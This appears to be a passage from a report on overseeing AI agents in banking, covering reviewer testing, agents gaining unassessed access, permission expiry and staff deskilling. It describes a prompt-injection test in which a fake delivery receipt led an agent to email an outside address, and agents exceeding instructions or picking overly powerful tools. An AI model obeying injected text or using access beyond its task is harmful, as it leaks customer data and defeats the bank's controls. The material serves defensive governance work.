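A reviewer who held every payment would catch every seeded error, so the bank should also report how many correct payments she held. In its advice on testing AI systems, the FSB says it is generally better to set performance thresholds before seeing the outputs than to decide afterwards what is good enough. The same should apply to reviewers, since a bank that has just learned that its reviewer catches 60% of seeded errors will be tempted to call that adequate.

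### Seeds that reviewers recognise

Reviewers will learn to spot planted errors if they can. For example, if the fake invoices used to test them all have round amounts, arrive just after lunch, or come from suppliers with no previous correspondence, a reviewer who notices the pattern can score 100% while approving real errors at the same rate as before.

A seeded error copied from a real one is harder to recognise than an invented one. It also has to hold up when the reviewer investigates. If she looks for the matching order and finds nothing, she may conclude that this is a test and learn to recognise others the same way. If she rings a real supplier about an account change the bank invented, the supplier will be confused and perhaps alarmed. The bank can ask a colleague to take such calls, or let her record that she would have called and then tell her the error was seeded.

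The bank can check whether she recognizes the seeds by comparing her results on them with her results on real errors. Suppose she catches 95% of the seeds but only 60 of the 100 real errors known to have passed through her queue over the same months, counting those identified by her own holds, the bank's reconciliations and suppliers' complaints. The seeds are then probably too easy or too familiar. Her true catch rate for real errors may be below 60%, because the 100 exclude any errors that nobody has found.

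A bank can fairly tell reviewers that it uses seeds without telling them which payments are seeds, just as airport screeners know about the fake weapons. But if a reviewer could lose a bonus or her job over a single miss, she has a strong reason to hold every doubtful payment and to compare notes with colleagues about what the latest seeds look like.

Seeds are harder to make where experts disagree about the right answer. A duplicate payment is plainly wrong, but two good AML investigators may differ over whether an alert deserves a report to the authorities. The FSB notes that firms may use subject-matter experts to evaluate generative AI, where there may be no verified right answer to test against. To test its reviewers, a bank could similarly have several experts judge cases separately and seed only the ones they agreed on. It would then know how reviewers handle clear cases, but less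 about how they handle borderline ones, where a person's judgement may matter most.

### Review times and override patterns

A firm can easily record how long each review takes. If checking an account change means opening the order and the supplier's record, a reviewer who approved the payment in three seconds didn't check it. A long review is much weaker evidence, since she may have left the payment open while doing something else. Setting a minimum time would mostly teach her to wait before clicking. Recording whether she opened both documents is more informative, although she can open them without reading them.

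Review times are most useful when compared with each other, because an attentive reviewer should slow down when a payment is odd. If she spends 25 seconds on both an ordinary invoice and one with a new account number, the bank has a good reason to give her more seeds with new account numbers.

Comparing how often reviewers override the agent is also useful, provided the bank assigns payments to them at random. Otherwise, one reviewer may hold more payments because she gets the difficult suppliers. Suppose two reviewers each see 20,000 payments over a month, and one holds 180 while the other holds 40. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the first reviewer may be catching far more errors or causing far more unnecessary delays, so the bank has to find out how many of the held payments were wrong.

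The FSB's draft recommends tracking when people override an AI system and using what the firm learns to improve both the system and the oversight. This works well for overrides that someone has confirmed were right, but approvals are riskier to learn from. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training an AI system on people's responses reinforces poor oversight. If the bank treats every approved payment as a correct example, each forged invoice the reviewer misses trains the agent to accept similar ones.

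### Blind second review of a sample

Seeds can only test for errors that the bank has thought of. To find others, the bank can give a sample of payments to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first decided. The FSB's draft suggests that staff who did not help design or develop an AI system should monitor it in use. The second reviewer should meet the same condition and have more time per payment than the first.

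A small sample is unlikely to find many of the errors a reviewer misses. If the first reviewer catches 7 of the day's 10 wrong payments and approves everything else, 3 of the 993 payments she approves are wrong. A random sample of 50 approved payments has an 86% chance of containing none of those 3, so the bank would probably find no errors even though she missed 30% of the wrong payments. The bank is more likely to find errors if it samples more heavily from payments involving new accounts or unusual amounts, but it must then correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

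If both reviewers check the same full set of payments, the firm can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 wrong payments in a month's set and the second finds 70, with 42 on both lists. The second reviewer has found 42 of the first's 60, or 70%. If she found 70% of all the errors, there are about 100 in total. The two reviewers have found 88 between them, so about 12 remain.

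This estimate, like the 91% figure for two reviewers, assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If there are also 50 forged invoices that neither reviewer can recognise, both lists stay the same and the bank still estimates that 12 errors remain, when the true number is 62. Reconciliations and suppliers' complaints can reveal such errors because they don't depend on anyone noticing the problem on the review screen.

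### One-off tests

APRA found that firms relied on point-in-time checks and on samples, which it considers "ill suited" to AI models that learn, adapt and degrade. Few of the firms it examined had continuous monitoring that could detect problems such as a control breaking down. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents, and often checked systems only after they had been introduced.

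APRA's criticism of one-off tests was about checks on AI systems, but it applies equally to the people who review an agent's work. A reviewer's catch rate depends on which errors the agent makes, how many payments reach her and how long she has been doing the job. Suppose she passes a test with 300 seeded errors in March, and in April the bank gives the agent a new model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes but is easier to fool with a forged invoice. Her March score, earned mostly by catching wrong amounts, would be a poor guide to how she will do in May.

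Sampling is hard to avoid, because seeds are themselves a sample and no bank can afford a blind second review of every payment. But a bank can sample continuously, planting a few seeds every day instead of 300 once a year, and add more whenever the agent changes. APRA expects monitoring to be continuous and in proportion to how critical the use is, so an agent that pays suppliers needs far more monitoring than one that sorts internal documents.

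## How do agents come to hold more access than was assessed?

Scope creep is any expansion of an agent's tools, data or tasks beyond those the bank assessed when it approved the agent. For example, a payments agent may gain the ability to email customers. Seeded errors and second reviews would not reveal this change, because they measure how well the reviewer checks payments, and the emails don't appear in the reviewer's queue.

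### Exceeding instructions and widening access

Scope creep occurs when a firm gives an agent more access or a riskier job without assessing the risks again. This is different from an agent exceeding its instructions, as the payments agent did when it took account numbers from invoices. The terms are not settled, however, and JPMorganChase uses "scope creep" in its letter to the FSB for an agent's behaviour, such as querying databases it doesn't need for its task.

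An agent exceeding its limit and a firm raising that limit are problems that need different controls. A runtime check can block an agent that tries to exceed its limit. But if the firm has raised the limit, the check allows the action because it is within the agent's permissions, and the log shows nothing unusual.

Scope creep also increases the damage an agent can do when it exceeds its instructions, since a confused agent can do more harm with eight tools than with five. According to the Financial Stability Board's June draft, even an agent with an unimportant task may have access to a large amount of sensitive data, and could seriously harm the firm or its customers.

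### Six ways access grows

Most firms have change control, a process for reviewing and approving changes to their systems before they go live. It works only if somebody recognises that a change needs review. A process built around AI models checks for new model versions, but an agent can gain a lot of access while its model stays the same. JPMorganChase recommends that validation of an agent cover the tools it calls, the data it retrieves, its memory and the way its steps fit together, as well as the model.

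The most obvious way for an agent to gain more access is through a new tool. Suppose suppliers keep sending invoices without order numbers, so the payments team asks for the agent to be given email. The IT department treats the agent as one more program that sends email, and checks that its messages will be delivered without considering what it might write in them.

An agent can also inherit an employee's permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents reach systems through access controls designed for people and ordinary software. In its example, a user logs in to GitHub, a website where programmers store code, with a common type of credential. Her agent can then use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every code repository she can open.

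At the bank, the agent might use the login of a clerk who moved from customer service to payments two years ago. Nobody removed her old access to customer records, but she never opens them, so it has done no harm. An agent using her login to find a missing address might well open them. If the clerk later gets more access for another project, the agent gets it too, but the bank's records show only a change to the clerk's permissions.

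Delegation widens access without changing any agent's permissions. The payments agent may have no access to customer records but be able to query a customer-service agent that does. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) warn in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* that individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. They work at the Santander banking group's AI lab, but the paper proposes a way to govern agents and does not report an incident at the bank. A bank's change control can miss such a chain because each agent still has exactly the tools it had when it was approved.

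A new model or new instructions can change what an agent does with the tools it already has. An old model might only have been able to look up one supplier at a time, while its replacement can write a query that returns all of them. The Financial Stability Board warns that AI vendors may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. The bank's change control then has nothing to review. Instructions are even easier to change, because someone can edit "pay valid invoices" to "pay valid invoices and resolve suppliers' complaints" in a text box without anyone treating it as a software release.

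The firm may also move the agent to a riskier task. According to the FSB's draft, firms often start using AI in less critical operations and extend it to critical ones as they grow comfortable with it. An agent that has paid for stationery for a year might start paying out insurance claims. Its code, model and tools could all stay the same, so a process that looks for technical changes wouldn't detect the move, even though a late or wrong payment would now affect someone recovering from a loss such as a house fire.

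Finally, a firm may raise an agent's approval threshold after the agent has performed well. For example, a bank might require human approval for payments above $10,000, then raise the threshold to $50,000 after six months without a known error. This is often reasonable, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose giving compliant agents more autonomy. But raising the threshold may look like a routine settings change, and the agent's record may not justify it.

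Most of that record consists of payments below $10,000, so it is weak evidence about larger ones. The relevant evidence is the record of payments between $10,000 and $50,000 from when people were still checking them. If there were 500 and the reviewer found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, by the same calculation as for seeded errors, and even that assumes the reviewer would have caught any errors. People also tend to leave limits where they were set, as Citigroup did with its loosened price control until after the London basket trade.

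### From 10 pairs of tools to 28

Suppose the payments agent began with five tools. It could read invoices, look up orders, look up suppliers' bank details, make payments and mark invoices as paid. Over a year, the bank adds three more:

- email, so that the agent can ask suppliers for missing order numbers
- customer records, because the payments team has started to handle refunds
- editing of supplier records, so that the agent can correct old addresses

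Suppose an agent is assessed with five tools and later gets three more. Each request for a new tool is sensible, and a different team approves each one. But *n* tools make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows from 10 to 28. If each team looks only at its own tool, nobody assesses the 18 new pairs.

Most of these pairs of tools are harmless, but an agent that can both read customer records and email suppliers can send a customer's details to someone outside the bank. It couldn't do this with either tool alone.

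Letting the agent edit supplier records adds two dangerous pairs of tools. With the payment tool, the agent can change a supplier's account number and then pay money into the new account, which is why firms usually give those two powers to different people. If the agent also reads invoices, a forged invoice may lead it to "correct" the account number in the supplier database. The runtime check described earlier, which compares the payment with that database, would then find a match and fail to stop the fraud.

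The number of pairs is a reason to check them, but it doesn't measure risk, because one dangerous pair matters more than 27 harmless ones. The count also leaves out chains of three or more tools. For example, a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice to look up a customer and email the fraudster the details, which would take the agent three tools. Eight tools make 56 groups of three, compared with 10 for five tools.

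Delegation adds further combinations of tools. If two agents each have five tools, with none in common, there are 20 possible pairs when they work separately and 45 when they can pass work to each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining how permissions combine across a firm's agents at the design stage, to find the combinations that need an approval step or narrower access.

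No bank will examine every chain. It could instead label each tool by whether it brings in text from outsiders, reads confidential data, or sends information out of the bank, then look hardest at any agent that can do all three. This depends on accurate labels. For example, payments often carry a short reference that the recipient can read, so someone who thought of the payment tool only as a way to send money would fail to label it as one that can send out information.

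### Evidence from finance and elsewhere

There is better evidence that firms' controls are weak than that agents' access has grown. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025), which oversees US broker-dealers, lists "Scope and Authority" among the risks of AI agents, meaning that an agent may act beyond what the user authorised or intended. FINRA presents this as a risk to consider, not as something its examiners found.

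FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems. Its separate list of ways to monitor generative AI includes tracking which model version a firm used and when. A firm that tracked only model versions would not notice when an agent was given a new tool.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's website, Ruppert describes conversations about agents between FINRA staff and "numerous" firms. Firms were beginning to explore agents for uses including surveillance, fraud detection and executing trades. Ruppert does not say how many firms there were or how much access the agents had.

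APRA comes closer to direct evidence because it examined a group of large financial firms. It found that their identity and access management systems had "not yet adjusted" to AI agents. It also found weak change management and weak controls over monitoring AI after launch and retiring it. The volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were also straining the firms' controls on changes and releases. This strain is separate from scope creep, but the people who would review an agent's new tool may be the same people who now have far more code to approve.

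These findings show that scope creep could easily go unnoticed at such firms. But APRA doesn't say how many firms have each weakness or describe an agent that gained unassessed access, so we can't tell from its findings how often scope creep happens. The Cambridge survey mentioned earlier doesn't show this either, because it measured the adoption of agents, not their access.

Figures from outside finance suggest that excess access is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Most of these accounts and workflows presumably did not involve AI agents, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which excessive permissions were a problem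 with agents too.

Even these figures describe excess access at one moment, and some of it may have been there from the start. To measure scope creep, a firm has to compare an agent's current permissions with the ones it assessed. If a bank has 40 agents and 12 hold a permission that is missing from their assessments, its scope creep rate is 30%. A bank with good records could calculate this in an afternoon, so being unable to do it would suggest gaps in the records.

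### Inventories, owners and identities

The first remedy is a list of the firm's agents and what each one can do. The FSB's draft describes banks whose inventories record each agent's identifier, tools, components and safeguards. Some banks also "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and record those boundaries. This is especially useful when several departments use the same agent, because each can check whether its own use is within the boundaries.

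An inventory that people fill in by hand will go out of date. The FSB found that some banks with little AI still keep theirs in spreadsheets. If a payments team gives an agent access to email in March but doesn't update the spreadsheet until December, the record is wrong for nine months. A bank can avoid this by automatically updating each agent's list of tools from the system that grants permissions. The inventory will still miss agents that employees set up themselves. APRA found staff using AI tools outside approved controls, at firms that often relied on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards instead of blocking it.

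Each agent also needs a named owner who answers for its approved use. JPMorganChase recommends clear human ownership of an agent and its controls. But the owner is often the manager whose team benefits when the agent can do more, so the owner shouldn't be the only person who approves new access. When an owner changes jobs, the bank should stop granting the agent new permissions until someone else takes over.

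Giving each agent its own identity solves part of the inheritance problem. If the payments agent has its own login, it no longer gains new permissions given to the clerk, and the log records its actions separately from hers. JPMorganChase describes three arrangements: an agent can have its own identity, represent a particular person, or act as a privileged part of the system. The choice affects what the agent may do and who is accountable.

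An agent that acts on behalf of users is the hardest to limit, because the same agent may work for both a clerk and a director, whose permissions differ. A safe rule is to allow only what both the user and the agent have permission to do. An agent approved only for invoices then can't read salary files, even when it works for a director who can.

A bank can give an agent a separate identity and still grant it far too much access on its first day. A separate identity also doesn't reveal who started a chain of delegation. If the customer-service agent looks up a record for the payments agent, the log may show only the customer-service agent. JPMorganChase therefore wants firms to record who authorised an important action and how that authority passed from one agent to the next.

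### Least privilege and permissions that expire

Under the rule of least privilege, an agent holds only the permissions its task needs, but it is hard to decide how narrowly to define the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea of separate permissions for each task to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Firms instead gave people permissions by role, because nobody could reset an employee's access every time she started something new. The 2026 paper argues that an agent's access can be reset for each task, because its tasks arrive as text that a computer can read. For example, to pay one $4,800 invoice, an agent needs access to that invoice, its order and the supplier's bank details, and permission to make one payment of that amount.

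A bank shouldn't rely on an agent to choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests in 544 scenarios, where 6 of 11 AI models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Withholding the more powerful tool is safer because the agent then can't misuse it.

Whatever decides which permissions each task needs can get it wrong. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested a system that predicts which permissions a user would grant. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident, but only 66.9% overall when it knew nothing of the user's earlier choices. Even a correct prediction may give the agent too much access, because users may allow more than the task needs. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps getting stuck, and a frustrated manager may give it access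 to everything.

Permissions can also expire when the agent has finished with them. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by counting one unit for each permission an agent held at a step that didn't need it.

An agent that looks up a supplier, pays it and emails a confirmation needs a different permission for each step. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two it doesn't need at each step, for a total of 6 units. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, it has no unneeded permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of 3 units. If it gets each permission when needed and loses it after that step, the total is 0.

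Yu and colleagues applied this count to 12 simulated workflows involving file storage, communication and cloud computing. The averages were:

| How the agent gets permissions | Total unneeded | Left over after last use | Still held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available in that field | 117.3 | 13 | 22.3 permissions |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 permissions |
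| Each one when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 permissions |
| Each one for a single step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of figures use the units described above. Granting each permission only when the agent needs it halves the total compared with granting the task's permissions at the start, but only expiry removes permissions left over after use.

They also tested an agent built on a small AI model in one simulated email task. After the agent sent an approved email, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. The second email went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The agent completed its assigned task in every run.

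The experiment's design guaranteed the zeros in the table, because the researchers had told the system exactly which permission each step needed, and no workflow repeated a permission or branched. A real payments agent may have to look up a supplier again after a payment fails, which the bank can't always predict. Twelve runs of a single email task can demonstrate expiry, but they can't be used to estimate how well it would work in a bank.

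Longer expiry periods are easier to arrange. The bank could let the agent's access to customer records lapse after 90 days unless someone renews it. This would remove forgotten permissions, which can stay dangerous for years, as Knight Capital's disused function did. But people may renew permissions without thinking, and software doesn't always make them easy to withdraw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and finds that few let users edit or revoke permissions they have already granted, though most of the five commercial agents it examines give users continuing control.

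### Events that force a reassessment

The FSB's draft recommends reassessing AI uses at regular intervals and after certain events, such as an incident, worsening performance or a decision to extend the use to critical operations. An annual reassessment alone could leave a dangerous pair of tools in place for almost a year. A firm can list the events in advance and, where possible, have its systems detect them:

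| Event | How the bank can catch it | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The access system refuses it until someone records an assessment | A new function in a tool the agent already has |
| Change to a login the agent uses | The access system alerts the agent's owner | A shared login that nobody has linked to the agent |
| Delegation to another agent | A gateway blocks requests between agents that aren't on an approved list | An employee who copies one agent's output into another |
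| New model version | The supplier must give notice, and the bank reruns a set of test cases every day | A change that the test cases don't cover |
| New instructions | A second person approves every edit | Instructions hidden in documents the agent reads |
| Riskier task | The owner must report it | Gradual growth that nobody thinks of as a new task |
| Higher approval threshold | The payment system requires an assessment first | A series of small increases |

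The model and the task are the hardest to control. A bank can plan to reassess an agent after every model update, but it has to know when an update has happened. APRA saw little evidence of contract terms covering model updates. JPMorganChase says firms using other companies' agents may depend on those companies for information, and it wants policymakers to set minimum expectations for the companies that supply them. A small insurer has much less power than JPMorganChase to demand contract terms on updates, so it may have to rely on its own daily tests.

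Giving an agent a riskier task may leave no technical trace, so a system that monitors permissions won't detect the change. If the bank defines the agent's access in business terms, some changes of task will also require a change of permission. For example, an agent that may pay only suppliers of office goods can't pay insurance claims until someone changes that rule.

An agent's access can grow well beyond what was assessed if the bank considers each increase separately. Suppose the bank requires a reassessment before it raises an approval threshold by more than 25%. Five increases of 20% would take a $10,000 threshold to almost $25,000 without a reassessment. The bank should instead compare each new threshold with the last one it assessed, so that the second increase would trigger a reassessment. It should do the same for changes to the agent's tools, data and instructions.

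### Comparing tool logs with the assessed purpose

A bank can look for scope creep by comparing the permissions it assessed, the permissions the agent now holds, and the ones the agent uses. Suppose the bank assessed 5 tools, and the agent now has 8 but, according to its log, used only 6 in the past 90 days. The 3 unassessed tools need an assessment, and the 2 unused tools are candidates for removal, although the agent may need one of them only at the end of the year.

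How much the agent uses its access also matters. If it handles about 30 refunds a day but opens 4,000 customer records, something is wrong even though it has permission to open them all. JPMorganChase suggests watching for agents that open customer records more broadly than their tasks require.

Such monitoring works only if the assessment stated a specific purpose, such as "issuing refunds that a clerk has approved". A purpose like "supporting the payments team" would justify opening almost any record. The standard also has to stay fixed. If monitoring software bases its standard on the past month's activity, it will soon classify 4,000 records a day as normal, particularly if the number has risen slowly.

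Logs also cannot show what an agent could do but hasn't done yet. An agent may be able to email customers' details to outsiders but never have done so, in which case the log shows no problem until someone tricks the agent into sending them. The bank therefore has to review the agent's permissions as well as how it uses them.

That review can become a rubber stamp too. A manager who has to confirm every permission of 40 agents with 8 tools each has 320 to review. If she sets aside two hours, she has 22.5 seconds for each, less than the payments reviewer has for each payment. She has a similar incentive to approve, since removing a permission the agent needs stops work at once.

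The bank could show the reviewer only the permissions that are new, unused or part of a dangerous combination. It could also make those permissions lapse unless she states which task needs them. And it could test her by listing a permission that the agent plainly shouldn't have, such as access to salary records. That entry should be fake, so that approving it doesn't give the agent access.

### Does constant reassessment stop useful work?

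Agents are useful partly because firms can connect them to new tools quickly. If every change needed a full risk assessment, firms would lose much of that benefit. Suppose a bank has 40 agents and each changes once a month, or 480 changes a year. At three working days each, the assessments would take 1,440 days, more than six people's full-time work. JPMorganChase asks for controls in proportion to an agent's risks, and it is right that a uniform process would waste effort on harmless changes.

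But a reassessment can focus on what has changed. Adding an eighth tool creates seven new pairs, so the bank doesn't have to examine all 28 again. The bank can also sort changes by how much review they need. If 60 of the 480 need three days each and the other 420 need half an hour each, the total falls to about 206 days, roughly one person's job. These figures are invented, and the time saved depends on how many changes really are minor.

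The team that wants a new tool is a poor choice to decide whether the change needs a full assessment, so the bank can set the rule beforehand. It might require a full assessment for any change that lets the agent send money or information outside the bank, read a new kind of confidential data, or edit records that another control relies on. All three of the payments agent's new tools would have met that test. Adding a second read-only database of orders probably wouldn't, and removing a tool should seldom need any assessment.

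Delaying an update can also be risky. A supplier's new model may be better at ignoring instructions hidden in invoices, and testing it for three weeks before installing it would leave the bank with the weaker model during that time. The bank could instead install the update at once and lower the agent's payment limit to $1,000 until the tests are finished.

A slow process also encourages people to bypass it. If the payments team has to wait three months for email access, someone may start pasting supplier queries into an AI tool the bank has never assessed. The bank should therefore set a deadline for the half-hour checks and assign enough staff to meet it.

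## Do staff lose the skills to check or replace an agent, and can a firm keep them?

Most people who can recognise a bad payment learned to by preparing payments themselves. Once an agent prepares them all, staff get much less of this experience. Deskilling means that people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work. It makes staff less able to check the agent's work and to run the fallback process.

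A payments team can lose the skills to check or replace an agent in three ways. An experienced clerk forgets how to settle a disputed invoice because she hasn't handled one since the agent arrived. A clerk who joined after the agent never learns how. And when an experienced clerk retires or loses her job, the team loses her knowledge. Some practice may bring back a forgotten skill, but someone who never had it must be taught from the beginning, and neither helps if the bank has too few people.

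### A three-day outage

Suppose the payments agent fails for three days, with 1,000 payments due each day. The bank has five trained staff who can each process a payment by hand every 12 minutes, or 40 a day. Together they process 600 of the 3,000 payments and leave 2,400 undone. The bank would need 25 trained staff to keep up.

Deskilling and departures make the shortfall worse. The figures below assume that staff whose skills have faded can process 25 payments a day, and that staff who never learned the work can't process any:

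| Team | Processed in three days | Left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Five practised staff | 600 | 2,400 |
| Five staff whose skills have faded | 375 | 2,625 |
| Three practised staff and two who never learned | 360 | 2,640 |
| Three practised staff, after two have left | 360 | 2,640 |

A manager reading the staff list would notice that two people had left, but not that two had never learned the work.

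Five people may be enough if most payments can wait. If only 150 a day are urgent, the team can make those and 50 others, and the rest become a backlog. If one in ten of the 2,400 delayed payments is risky, 240 extra cases go to a reviewer who has time for only 100 a day, including new ones.

APRA expects firms to have "credible fallback processes" where AI supports critical operations. Few of the large firms it examined had shown robust contingency planning or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. Some depended heavily on one provider for several uses. An outage at that provider could stop several agents at once, such as those handling payments, refunds and claims, and the same small team couldn't cover for all of them.

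### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The machine handles the routine cases, and people get the ones it can't handle, which tend to be the hardest. But people build and keep their skills through routine cases, so they have less practice when they have to handle a hard one.

This is a problem for the earlier advice to send the reviewer only the riskiest 100 payments. She gets 4.8 minutes for each instead of 28.8 seconds, but she no longer sees the 900 ordinary ones that would have shown her how each supplier usually bills. Over a few years, she could end up knowing less about what to look for.

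Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of agents weakens the critical thinking, vigilance and task knowledge that oversight requires, and that newcomers may never develop them. They draw on research into older kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own work, and early experiments, including one that linked AI-assisted essay writing to reduced brain connectivity. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but they don't measure how much skill an agent's overseers lose or how quickly.

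The claim also combines problems that need different remedies. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes between a reviewer who defers to the machine, an expert who hasn't been following the current situation, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. The expert may only need a briefing, but the reviewer whose competence has deteriorated needs practice, because a better screen or a day's rest won't restore it.

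Some kinds of oversight leave staff more practice than others. A reviewer who has to read the order and work out the correct payment before seeing the agent's figure still does part of the job. Recording her judgement first may therefore help preserve her skill as well as catch errors, although it won't teach her to prepare a payment from start to finish.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Experience with an agent may well teach a reviewer when to trust it, but it can't give her practice at work she no longer does.

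### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed case close to finance. It covers an accounting firm, referred to as AccComp, that has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies. In 2008, AccComp installed software to manage records of clients' buildings, machinery and other long-lasting assets. The software calculated depreciation, the fall in an asset's value over time, and produced the tax reports. This work was difficult because the country's accounting rules differed from its tax rules, and differences between the two sets of figures could build up for years if nobody adjusted them.

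The software did the job so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports before submitting them, though they were legally responsible for the contents. They rarely opened the function that explained the software's calculations. When the tax agency asked questions, one accountant copied the answers the software suggested.

In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no such functions, because they wanted one system for everything. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and found they no longer knew how to do the work. Nobody recorded the depreciation differences the old software had handled automatically. The firm discovered this some months later, when clients and the tax agency asked why balance sheets didn't match. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the software.

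AccComp suffered all three kinds of loss. An accountant with 15 years at the firm and extensive experience of this work felt unsure how to do it by hand. Two others had joined around the time the firm introduced the software and never learned the finer points of the work. The employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date disliked the decision to withdraw the software and left soon afterwards.

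Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a vicious circle. The software made the work easier, so the accountants had less reason to understand the work. As they understood less, they found it harder to work without the software and depended on it more. Managers also saw no need to enforce training, because the firm's results were good. They encouraged the accountants to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and one accountant recalled tuning out of the internal sessions because the software already had the rules built in.

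To regain their skills, the accountants studied tax rules and the old software's manual, and worked backwards from its records to learn how it had reached its figures. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. The accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the decision to withdraw the software, but a recovery that long would be far too slow in a payments outage.

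The study used 25 interviews with 16 people, and the researchers began after the trouble had started. They had no test results for the accountants' skills from before or after, so they couldn't measure the loss. Some of the accountants' difficulty may have come from the new system, which required much more manual work. The unrecorded depreciation is stronger evidence than the accountants' memories, because outsiders noticed its effects. But the study covers only one firm, which the researchers chose because its skills had eroded, and the firm's software was a specialised accounting program, not an AI agent.

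The case also does not show that AccComp was wrong to automate. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought such software highly beneficial and believed his team had been caught off guard because it had become complacent. The firm had seven years of faster work with fewer errors. Its clearest mistake was to remove the software without first checking whether anyone could do the work.

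### Evidence from banks, hospitals and programming

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied bank staff after an AI system took over their central task. According to the University of Passau, the researchers interviewed 60 loan consultants in 2019. The consultants could not change or reject the system's lending decisions but had to justify them to customers. Lending skills could easily fade under these conditions. But the study was about how the consultants saw their professional role, and interviews can't establish whether they had become worse at judging loans. A direct test would have bank staff assess loan cases without AI before the system is introduced, then again a year or two later.

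In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed job cuts linked to a voice bot, a system that talks to customers on the phone. The reversal is evidence about staff capacity rather than fading skill, because a skilled team can still be too small. Other banks may keep their experienced staff if they reverse such cuts quickly, but may have to train new people if they wait a year.

The best-known measurement of performance without AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at several centres before and after the doctors began using it regularly (795 before and 648 after, according to The Hospitalist).

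Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later colonoscopies. The rate fell at every centre, though by widely varying amounts. The doctors were experienced, and their detection rate fell within months of starting to use AI routinely, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*.

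However, the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so busier doctors may have missed more. Gan and Gan add that the study can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. Doctors used to AI might have searched less carefully without it while still being able to recognise an adenoma. Less careful checking would be a problem for a bank too, but the bank could fix it faster than it could restore lost knowledge.

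The study is a good reason to test staff without their AI system, but its numbers don't apply to payments. The 22.4% detection rate is the share of all patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, and many patients had none, so it doesn't show how many adenomas the doctors missed.

In 2026, Shen and Tamkin reported an Anthropic trial in which people learned to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Gan and Gan cite it as evidence that AI help can affect learning, and note that results differed with how people used the AI. They also caution that it doesn't measure long-term decline. The trial is relevant to clerks who join after the agent is introduced, not to experienced ones. If the same pattern holds in payments, it may matter whether new clerks use the agent to understand invoices or just to get through the queue.

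### Why better automation can leave a weaker fallback

Deskilling can happen even when managers are not careless. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model in which an organisation foresees the loss of skill, bears the full cost of every missed error, and still chooses to let the skill lapse.

In the model, people and an automated checker both look for errors, and the evidence they provide adds up. If staff wrongly flag 5% of correct cases, the share of errors they catch is:

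Φ(√(*B* + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

*B* is what people can detect without special training, *K* is what their skill adds, and *G* is what the automated checker adds. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Gan and Gan set *B* at 0.25 and compared three checkers. When a checker fails, its *G* drops to 0.

| Checker | Skill kept (*K*) | Caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
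|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
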